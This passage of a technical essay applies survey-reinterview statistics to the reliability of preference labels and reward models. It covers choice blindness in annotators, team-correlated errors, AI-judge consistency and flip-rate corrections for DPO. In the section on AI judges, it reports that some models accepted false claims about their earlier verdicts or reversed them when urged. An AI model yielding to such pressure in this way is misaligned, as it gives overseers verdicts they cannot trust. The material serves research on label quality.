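Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on 50 people recruited through Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public preference dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response under a heading stating that the participant had chosen it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

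Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people did not object to any of their four swaps. One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by tracing the name to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

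Wu had language models sort the explanations, then checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote | Swaps |
|---|---|
| That the displayed response was not the one they chose | 18 |
| Reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 |
| Reasons too vague to match to either | 71 |

Participants clearly adopted the substituted text in only 42 cases. In 69 others they wrote as if their original choice were still on the screen. They may not have read the page again, or they may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91 percent is therefore the rate at which people left a false record uncorrected, and fewer may have been unaware of it. As Wu points out, the wrong label stays in the data whether or not a silent annotator noticed the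 swap.

Given these results, an annotator's confirmation is very weak evidence that a label is correct. Suppose a software fault has reversed 10 percent of a company's stored labels. If annotators confirm every correct label and 91 percent of the reversed ones, 9.2 percent of the confirmed labels will still be wrong.

Wu's page made the swaps hard to spot because it showed only one response, without its letter or the alternative. Professional tools often keep both responses on the screen, so annotators who use them might catch more errors. Wu also acknowledges that having to write an explanation could have made the swaps easier or harder to detect. A company that relies on confirmation should plant some false records to find out how many its own annotators catch.

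The experiment does not show that the participants' preferences were unstable. Someone who misses a swap might still pick the same response when asked again a week later, but Wu leaves that test to future work. A false record might even change the next answer. Wu cites an experiment on choices between faces in which covert swaps influenced what people chose later.

### A false reminder in a benefits survey

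People also accept false records of facts about their own lives. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, studied a mistake in a German survey that interviews the same households every year. Interviewers remind households whether they were receiving unemployment benefit at the previous interview. One year, because of a data error, interviewers told 393 households that they had been receiving it, although those households had said the payments had ended. About 70 percent did not correct the interviewer.

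Government records for 354 of the households showed that 74 had been receiving the benefit, so the reminder happened to be true for them. Of the other 280, for which it was false, 64 percent did not correct it. The wording probably contributed, because the interviewer asked when the benefit had ended, not whether the reminder was right, so respondents had to contradict the interviewer to correct it.

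Eggs and Jäckle found that respondents accepted the false reminder more often when the facts were harder to remember. Among people with two or more periods on benefit around the time of the previous interview, 84 percent accepted it, compared with 60 percent of the others. The researchers had expected unmotivated respondents to accept it more often, but found no sign of this. Of those who accepted the reminder, 12 percent then misreported whether they were currently receiving the benefit, compared with 1 percent of those who corrected it.

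If preference labels follow the same pattern, annotators will most readily confirm a false record when the two responses were close. A fresh choice is also most likely to differ from the first on those comparisons. A company that wants to know whether annotators stand by their choices should hide the first choice and ask for a new one.

### The same mistake both times

Even a perfectly independent repeat cannot reveal a mistake that an annotator makes every time. Suppose an annotator takes "helpful" to mean "long" and always picks the longer response. If the longer response is the more helpful one in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, 400 of the labels are wrong by the company's definition. Repeating all 1,000 comparisons would still give a g of zero. If every annotator reads the word this way, they will all agree, so second annotators would not reveal the problem either.

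Biemer lists repeated misreading, along with memory, as a cause of correlated errors. But in the coin model, an annotator who always picks the longer response has no response variance, and a g of zero measures that correctly, because the labels consistently record which response was longer.

The teacher survey had a question that people could misread in this way. It asked whether respondents were regular teachers, long-term substitutes or "itinerant" teachers, who work at more than one school. According to Jenkins and Wetzel, earlier research had found that many respondents did not know the word. After interviewers discussed the discrepancies, the first answers turned out to have overstated the share of regular teachers by 1.6 percentage points and understated the share of itinerant teachers by 1.5. If the question had simply been repeated, respondents who misread the word both times would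 have been counted as consistent.

Asking in a different way can expose such mistakes. Biemer reports that in 1994, confusing instructions on one of the drug survey's answer sheets led many people who had not used marijuana to say they had. An estimated 4.1 percent of non-users made this error, and the rate fell to 1.4 percent the next year, after the survey's designers fixed the sheet. Only about 8 percent of people had used the drug, so the 1994 rate implies that roughly a third of those recorded as users on that sheet were non-users. Analysts could detect the problem because people also reported their marijuana use in two other ways during the interview.

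An auditor of preference labels can likewise change the feature that annotators may be misusing. To test whether annotators favor length, the auditor could take a few hundred comparisons and add uninformative sentences to the losing response. If annotators then switch to that response more often than they do in unchanged repeats, they are rewarding length. These results belong in a separate table, because an altered comparison is not a repeat.

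### Errors shared by a team

Annotators can learn the same mistake from one instructor or pick it up from one interface. Interviewers can cause the same problem in surveys. Ghosh describes how answers from a cluster of households may resemble one another because the same interviewer collected them. The Census Bureau's model calls the resulting error correlated response variance and treats it separately from simple response variance. Asking the same annotator again does not measure this error, because the annotator's training is the same both times.

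A slight correlation between labels from the same team can matter more than a lot of wavering by individual annotators, because individual wavering averages out over many labels and the habits of a few instructors do not. Suppose ten teams, each with its own instructor, label 10,000 comparisons each, and any two labels from the same team have a correlation of 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, so the 100,000 labels are worth only about 990 independent ones for estimating an overall figure, such as how often people prefer the longer response.

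Survey statisticians address this problem by assigning interviewers' workloads at random, a method that goes back to Mahalanobis. Interviewers normally work in their own areas, so if one reports more unemployment than another, the cause may be the interviewer or the neighbourhood. If the office instead divides an area's households at random among several interviewers, each gets a similar mix. Any difference in their results beyond what chance would produce then comes from the interviewers.

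A company can do the same with annotation teams. Suppose two teams each judge 2,000 comparisons drawn at random from the same pool, and one team chooses the longer response 62 percent of the time while the other does so 54 percent of the time. If the labels are independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 points, so the teams are applying different standards. A repeat audit could easily miss this, since both teams might have a g of 20 percent. If one team had judged computer code and the other had judged letters, the gap would not show that their standards differ.

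Assigning work at random shows that the teams differ but not why. They may differ because of their instructors or because of the people they recruited. To separate these causes, the company also has to assign new annotators to instructors at random. It needs more than two instructors to conclude much about training in general.

Comparing teams also doesn't reveal an error they all share. If the interface cuts off long responses after 20 lines, every team will judge the same truncated text. The company could detect this by giving a random half of the annotators a different version of the interface, or by having an expert judge some comparisons from the complete text.

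### Annotators who did not return

An audit can also overstate stability when the least consistent people are missing from the second round, and weights may not correct for this. NORC, which conducts the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, found that its 1992 reinterview included too few people with less education and lower incomes. It supplied weights to adjust for this, but they did not seem to change the results much. That is only partly reassuring, because people with the same education and income can differ greatly in how often they change their answers.

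An audit is especially likely to understate g if the company dismissed annotators for careless work but still trains on their labels.

### AI judges

Companies increasingly use language models instead of people to judge responses. An auditor can rule out memory of the earlier verdict by starting a new conversation for each repeat. The verdict may still vary, because a language model normally samples each word at random from the likely ones.

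*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on the same material, with the same instructions and settings. In one test, the models read two conversations with chatbots and decided which was better or whether they were tied. Qwen 3, the steadiest of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases. Two of its runs therefore differed, on average, in between 26 and 39 percent of cases, depending on how often it gave three different verdicts. Qwen 3 was no steadier than the people in the studies of text labelling and chatbot responses, who changed 26 and 32 percent of their answers, though the tasks were different. Stronger models released since then may be steadier.

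Turning sampling off makes a model pick the likeliest word every time, so its verdict should stay the same. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether this also made the verdicts better. The models had to decide whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarised, and the researchers compared their answers with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50 percent:

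| Judge | Single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

With sampling off, each judge gave the same answers each time but was slightly less accurate than in an average single run with sampling on. Taking the majority of three runs helped a little because it removed some of the random variation. More runs cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time, so repeated votes from one model are more like one annotator answering many times than a panel of different people.

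Asking an AI judge to confirm its verdict is also a poor check. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, but their first answers, including their reasons, were still visible in the conversation. When the first answer was only a letter, without reasons, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 51.7 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent. Wu also stated the models' choices correctly and urged them to reconsider. Among the 13 models properly tested this way, the median model changed its choice 91 percent of the time.

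Some AI judges nearly always repeat their scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3 percent. The people who rated the similarity of chatbot responses for Qiu and colleagues repeated their exact score only 74 percent of the time, even though their scale had just five points and they rated again within minutes.

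Nine people also scored the 300 responses, and the models' scores correlated only weakly with the people's average scores, at 0.275 and 0.340. The correlation between any two of the people averaged 0.967, so disagreement among them cannot explain the models' poor results. Tiwari did not ask them to score anything twice, so their own repeatability is unknown. LLaMA-3-8B scored the responses an average of 23 points higher than people did, and running it again would have produced the same inflated scores nearly every time.

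## Using the results

Statistical offices use reinterviews mainly to find unreliable questions and to choose between wordings. An AI company can do the same with its annotation guidelines. It can also use the gross difference rate, g, to judge its reward models, because g limits how accurately any model can predict individual labels.

### Choosing between wordings

According to the Census Bureau's *American Community Survey 2012 Content Reinterview Survey*, the people who plan the American Community Survey need reliability figures to develop and test better methods. For example, in early 2006 the Bureau tested six new yes-or-no disability questions for the survey, about difficulties such as seeing, hearing and walking. They produced more reliable answers than the old set and were better at identifying people with disabilities, so the Bureau adopted them in 2008.

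A second test, in 2022, had a less clear outcome. The National Center for Health Statistics, another federal agency, had proposed switching to a set of questions that more than 90 countries use. These offer four answers, from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all". According to the disability volume of the test's evaluation report (Steinweg, Young and colleagues, 2023), the Bureau set its criteria before it saw the data, ranking reliability first and the share of unanswered questions second. It also agreed in advance that it might accept lower reliability, because earlier research had found the new questions valid.

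The reliability results were mixed. The new questions generally had a lower g than the old ones under the standard definition, which counts people who report "a lot of difficulty" or worse. They had a higher g under a broader definition that also counts "some difficulty". The new questions sometimes had a worse index of inconsistency, and otherwise the two sets did not differ significantly on it.

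Much of this pattern could come from how many people each definition counts as disabled. The new questions classified 8.1 percent of people as disabled under the standard definition, compared with 13.9 percent for the old ones. If two rounds of answers were unrelated, they would differ for 14.9 percent of people with the new questions and 23.9 percent with the old ones. So if the indexes were equal, g would be about 38 percent lower for the new questions, only because they count fewer people. The broader definition counts many more people than the old questions do, which raises g.

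An interagency committee concluded that the new questions met both criteria and recommended them. In *Comment on the Census Bureau's Proposal* (2023), a patients' advocacy group objected that the existing questions already missed millions of people with chronic illnesses and mental health conditions, and that the new ones would miss more. A reinterview cannot settle that dispute because it does not show who ought to count as disabled. In February 2024, after many such objections, the Bureau announced that it would keep the existing questions for the 2025 survey.

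### Revising the guidelines

When a question in the schools survey has a high index, the Bureau puts it through cognitive testing, in which people explain how they understood the question, and then recommends changes. Miller and Ennis write that if some groups find a question vague, "the question can be improved (not the respondents)".

Bushery and colleagues suspected several faults in the wording. One question asked whether a school had a programme to prevent drug, alcohol "and/or" tobacco use, so a school with a programme for only two of these might answer either way. Other questions used undefined terms. The teacher questionnaire switched back and forth between a teacher's main field and other fields. About a quarter of the teachers who taught only in their main field failed to mark a later question about other fields as "not applicable".

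Annotation guidelines can combine two questions in one. For example, "Which response is more helpful and honest?" leaves annotators to decide for themselves what to do when one response is more helpful and the other more honest. A company could ask about each quality separately, or state which takes priority. If annotators judge several qualities, it could have them finish judging one before starting the next.

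When a randomised test compares old and new guidelines, g is a fair measure if annotators choose between two responses whose names the auditor has assigned at random. For rare labels such as "unsafe", the index is safer, because new guidelines may change how often annotators use the label, just as the new disability questions changed how often people reported a disability.

The company also needs to check that a lower g doesn't come from annotators following a habit, such as always choosing the longer response. It can do this by comparing their choices with expert rulings and by looking for a jump in how often the longer response wins.

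The Census Bureau was better at finding bad questions than at fixing them. After three rounds of the schools survey, Bushery and colleagues counted only a handful of questions that the Bureau had evaluated, revised and evaluated again. In the next round, 42 percent of the 95 questions that Miller and Ennis checked in the public school survey had a high index. The Bureau tends to check questions that look doubtful, so this figure does not describe the whole questionnaire. Still, a company should budget for a second audit from the start.

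### The coin inside the reward model

Even with perfect guidelines, some answers will change, and the usual reward model already allows for this. It uses a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by two statisticians. If the responses have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person chooses A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is a coin model like the one that Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker used for survey answers. The gap between the scores sets the coin's bias, and each label is one toss. If every annotator tossed the same coin, the expected g would follow from the gap:

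| Gap between scores | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring response | Expected g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

The model can estimate how much better one response is than another only if the labels are somewhat inconsistent. If everyone chose A every time, a wider gap between the scores would always fit the labels slightly better. When 73 percent of labels favour A, the best-fitting gap is 1. Annotators' wavering over a close comparison therefore helps the reward model learn that the responses are close.

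Lasting disagreement between annotators also narrows the gap, so a reward model's P predicts how often two annotators will disagree. This is at least as often as one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer.

An auditor can check whether the reward model is overconfident by calculating 2P(1 − P) for each repeated comparison, where P is the model's predicted probability, and comparing the average with g, the share of answers that annotators changed. If the average is 15 percent and g is 25 percent, the model is overconfident. Annotators' memory of their first answers usually makes g too low, which strengthens that conclusion. An average above g is inconclusive, because annotators may also differ from one another in lasting ways.

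### How accurate a model can be

Companies often judge a reward model by how many labels it predicts correctly. If annotators would not give all the same labels again, no model can predict every label, and g is a rough estimate of the highest accuracy a model can reach.

Imagine a predictor that knows every annotator's probabilities for every comparison. It always names the more likely answer. If that answer has probability m, the predictor is right with probability m, and two answers from the annotator differ with probability 2m(1 − m). Since m is at least one half, 2m(1 − m) is at least 1 − m. Averaging over all comparisons gives

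average accuracy ≥ 1 − g

For the upper limit, rewrite 2m(1 − m) as ½ − 2(m − ½)². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so

average accuracy ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2g)) / 2

With a g of 32 percent, the best possible predictor is right on 68 to 80 percent of comparisons. It is right on 80 percent if, on every comparison, annotators choose one response with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, because they then change their answer 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time. It is right on 68 percent if annotators choose either response with equal probability on 64 percent of comparisons and always give the same answer on the other 36 percent. Half of the answers in the first group then change, which again gives a g of 32 percent, and the predictor gets half of the first group and all of the second right, or 32 + 36 = 68 percent.

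| g | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% | 89% |
| 25% | 75% | 85% |
| 32% | 68% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 72% |

An ordinary reward model does not take the annotator's identity as input, so its ceiling depends on how often different annotators disagree. The same formulas apply with that rate in place of g. If two annotators disagree on 36 percent of comparisons, the ceiling is between 64 and 76 percent.

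These limits can change how good a result looks. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8 percent of the choices that participants had marked "much better", compared with 59.6 percent for a language model asked directly. The reward model may have little left to gain, even though 72.8 percent sounds mediocre, because the returning participants repeated only 73.9 percent of such choices. At that repeat rate, someone who knew each participant's habits could predict at most about 74 to 85 percent of them.

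The range is very rough because it is based on only 46 choices. It may also be too low because moves to "about the same" count as changes.

### From g to a flip rate

The upper limit also gives the flip rate, f, which is how often annotators record the opposite of their settled preference. If this rate is the same for every comparison, a perfect model misses only the flipped labels, so f is one minus the upper limit, or (1 − √(1 − 2g)) / 2. Gordon and colleagues applied this formula to toxic comments. When g is 32 percent, f is 20 percent.

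A company that knows the flip rate f, the share of labels that differ from annotators' settled preferences, can estimate how often a reward model matches those preferences. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the flips, its accuracy on the settled preferences is (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − 2f). With a flip rate of 20 percent, a model that matches 74 percent of the labels would match 0.54 / 0.6, or 90 percent, of the settled preferences.

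All this assumes that every comparison is equally likely to flip, but people in the kidney studies almost never changed their answers on easy comparisons and often did on contested ones. If annotators choose at random on 64 percent of comparisons and are certain about the rest, g is still 32 percent, but no comparison has the 20 percent flip rate that the formula gives. Annotators' memory of their earlier answers also distorts the estimate. If it halves the measured g to 16 percent, the formula gives a flip rate of about 9 percent.

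### Training with a flip rate

Several training methods take the flip rate as an input. Most build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Like reward modelling, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

Uniform flips pull every learned probability towards one half. *ROPO* (2024) gives the exact amount. If the true chance of choosing A is P and a share η of labels flip, the trained model learns

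P + (1 − 2P)η

If 20 percent of labels flip, a 95 percent preference becomes 77 percent, a 60 percent preference becomes 56 percent, and an even split stays even. The better response keeps its lead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, but its lead shrinks, and it shrinks most when the preference is clear.

In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan undo this shrinkage by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let L(recorded) be the ordinary loss for a label and L(reversed) the loss if the label were the other way round. For a flip rate ε, the new loss is

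[(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why it works, let a be the ordinary loss for the correct label and b the loss for the wrong one. The company records the correct label with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε. The average of the numerator is then

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)a − εb] + ε[(1 − ε)b − εa] = (1 − 2ε)a

The terms in b cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves a. On average, training proceeds as if nobody had flipped a label.

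The correction removes the bias, but noisy labels still carry less information. For a simplified type of model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If 20 percent of labels are flipped, a company needs about 2.8 times as many labels to get the same guarantee as with no flips. At 50 percent, the labels are pure noise and the formula divides by zero.

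*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real flip rates between 5 and 20 percent, which corresponds to a g between 9.5 and 32 percent. The company has to choose a value, and a repeat audit is a better way to do so than guessing.

Some losses can be used without knowing the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) considers losses for which a, the loss on a correct label, and b, the loss when that label is flipped, always add up to the same constant, C. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, the average loss is (1 − ε)a + ε(C − a), or (1 − 2ε)a + εC. The reward model with the lowest loss on correct labels therefore also has the lowest loss on the noisy labels, for any uniform flip rate below one half. The usual Bradley–Terry loss doesn't have this property.

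### Errors in close comparisons

Corrections that assume uniform flips give wrong results when annotators change their answers mainly on close comparisons. If a share q of the labels favour A, the corrected loss trains the model towards a probability of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) that A is preferred. If the company measured a g of 32 percent, it would set ε to 20 percent.

| Share of labels for A | Probability that the corrected loss aims for |
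|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% |
| 100% | 133% |

The correction changes nothing on comparisons where an annotator's choice is a coin toss, so it doesn't help where the labels are unstable. On comparisons where annotators never change their answer, it sets a target probability above 100 percent. The model can't reach that target, so training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores until something else stops it.

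The third row shows a different problem. Annotators may really prefer A 80 percent of the time, as Zaller and Feldman's account of opinions would allow. Treating the other 20 percent of their answers as flipped labels would then turn a moderate preference into certainty.

A company should correct only for the part of g that comes from slips such as misclicks, which it can estimate from clear comparisons. If annotators change 2 percent of their answers on pairs where one response is plainly broken, the flip rate on those pairs is about 1 percent, which is a safer value for ε than 20 percent.

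Another approach lets the flip rate vary with features of the responses. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues assume that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that a separate process may then flip it. Training alternates between estimating the flip probabilities and adjusting the language model. On datasets where some items were noisier than others, this method predicted preferences better than ordinary DPO and other methods.

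With one label per person, a 60 to 40 split could reflect a weak preference with no flips or a strong one with many. The method can distinguish these cases only by relying on assumptions about which features cause flips. A repeat audit can partly test those assumptions. If annotators don't change their answers more often on comparisons the method marks as prone to flips than on others, the company has little reason to trust the method.

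### Wrong labels on purpose

Wu deliberately added wrong labels to training data to measure how much they harm reward models. He used a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 pairs of responses for training and 8,552 for testing. He reversed between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. He then trained two types of reward model, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion.

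Reversing 16.3 percent of labels halved DeBERTa's average score gap in favour of the response that people had chosen, while Gemma's gap halved at 32.6 percent. The DeBERTa figure is consistent with the formula in *ROPO*, which implies that the score gap for a 95 percent preference halves when about 15 percent of labels are reversed. The formula also implies that every gap should halve by the time 25 percent are reversed, so Gemma held up better than a model that reproduced the label frequencies would have.

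Accuracy fell much more slowly. The table shows the results for DeBERTa:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

The last two columns resemble a net and a gross difference rate. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the model switched away from the human choice on about 6.1 percent of test pairs and towards it on about 5.2 percent. These switches nearly cancelled out, so someone looking only at accuracy would have seen almost no change. Some of the switching might also occur between two training runs on identical labels.

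Reversing labels also made the reward models worse at choosing responses. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the answer each reward model scored highest. He then scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half of the labels were reversed, the selected answers were no better than random picks. Yet the scores from the models trained on reversed labels kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a company that tracked those scores would have seen an apparent improvement.

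Models trained with half the labels reversed still scored some responses above others. Their rankings partly followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between a response's length and its score.

Some of the original labels were also wrong. Wu infers that 10 to 15 percent were, because Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators only about 63 percent of the time. With his reversals, the total is 23 to 26 percent at DeBERTa's halfway point and 36 to 38 percent at Gemma's. A company that estimates a flip rate of 20 percent from an audit should compare it with these totals, not with the 16.3 and 32.6 percent of labels that Wu reversed. Companies also use much larger reward models, which may tolerate more noise or make its effects harder to detect.

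Wu also reversed 30 percent of the labels selectively. Reversing the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, while reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa's choice changed on 23 percent of test pairs after the clearest pairs were reversed and on 40 percent after the closest pairs were. One possible reason is that many other comparisons support a clear pair's original label and outweigh the reversed one, while fewer involve the subtle differences in close pairs.

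Honest wavering over close pairs may be less harmful. Wu reversed every label in the group, which trained the model toward the opposite of what people had preferred. Annotators who guess reverse only about half, so their labels don't push the model in either direction. His result applies more directly to systematic errors in close pairs, such as a habit of choosing the longer response when the two seem equal.

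A repeat audit can also find labels that software has reversed, if the auditor compares the new answers with the labels in the training file. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that people found only months after the release, by manual inspection. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. A bug on that scale in human labels would push the apparent g close to 50 percent even if the annotators gave the same answers both times.

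### More annotators

If clearer guidelines don't lower g enough, the company can ask more people about each comparison and keep the majority answer. This works well against independent slips, but it also removes minority views, as the next table shows. The middle column assumes that annotators share a settled preference and record it correctly 80 percent of the time. The last column assumes that a quarter of people always choose B and the rest always choose A.

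| Annotators per comparison | Majority matches the shared preference | Labels that go to the smaller camp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 25% |
| 3 | 90% | 16% |
| 5 | 94% | 10% |

When the majority of five annotators decides each label, an answer that a quarter of people would give becomes the label only a tenth of the time. The company can avoid this by training on all five answers instead of the majority, so that a reward model can learn the 75 to 25 split. But as Wu also argues, more annotators don't help with errors caused by the wording or layout of the task.

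### Weights and weak preferences

The company can give less weight to labels from tasks with a high flip rate. The error limit in *Provably Robust DPO* implies that 100 labels with a 20 percent flip rate are about as useful as 44 labels with a 5 percent flip rate. But if annotators label code consistently and often change their answers about advice to grieving people, this weighting makes the model learn mostly from the code. Setting the weights separately within each type of task avoids that problem.

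Dropping weak preferences is a cruder form of weighting. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 291 of its 821 judgements after leaving out ties and "slightly better" choices. Weak preferences are noisy, but they still carry information. In the earlier hypothetical month of labels, annotators changed 35 percent of their slight preferences. That implies a flip rate of 23 percent, so more than three quarters of those labels would still match the settled preference.

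A reward model trained only on strong preferences also gets no examples of nearly equal responses, so it may learn score gaps that are too wide. If the company drops the weak preferences from the test set too, the model's measured accuracy will rise even though the model hasn't changed. For example, a model that is right on 90 percent of clear pairs and 60 percent of close ones scores 84 percent when a fifth of the pairs are close, and 90 percent when the close pairs are removed.

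### Removing inconsistent annotators

Removing annotators is the riskiest remedy, partly because a careful annotator can change many answers by chance. Suppose 100 annotators all have a true g of 25 percent and each repeats 20 comparisons. By chance alone, about ten of them will change at least eight answers, an apparent rate of 40 percent or more. Dismissing those ten would not make the labels more stable. If annotators judge different kinds of comparison, the company may also dismiss the people who were given the hardest ones.

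Removing annotators can also shift the results, judging by the 18.6 percent of harm verdicts that Ghafouri and colleagues reported as changed. A filter meant to improve quality can also determine whose standards count. Before removing any annotators, the company should compare the verdicts with and without them and check whether they favour one kind of answer.

A bonus for consistency has a similar danger, because annotators can earn it by always choosing the longer response. Reward models already tend to favor longer responses, and even the models Wu trained on the original labels gave them somewhat higher scores, with a correlation of 0.16. If g falls from 25 to 15 percent after a bonus begins, while the longer response's share of wins rises from 55 to 65 percent, the annotators have probably started choosing by length.

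Nobody has yet shown which of these remedies produces the best reward model for a given g. A company can find out for its own data by training one model on all the labels and another on the treated labels. It should then test both models on the same new comparisons, each judged by several annotators, without removing close pairs or inconsistent annotators.
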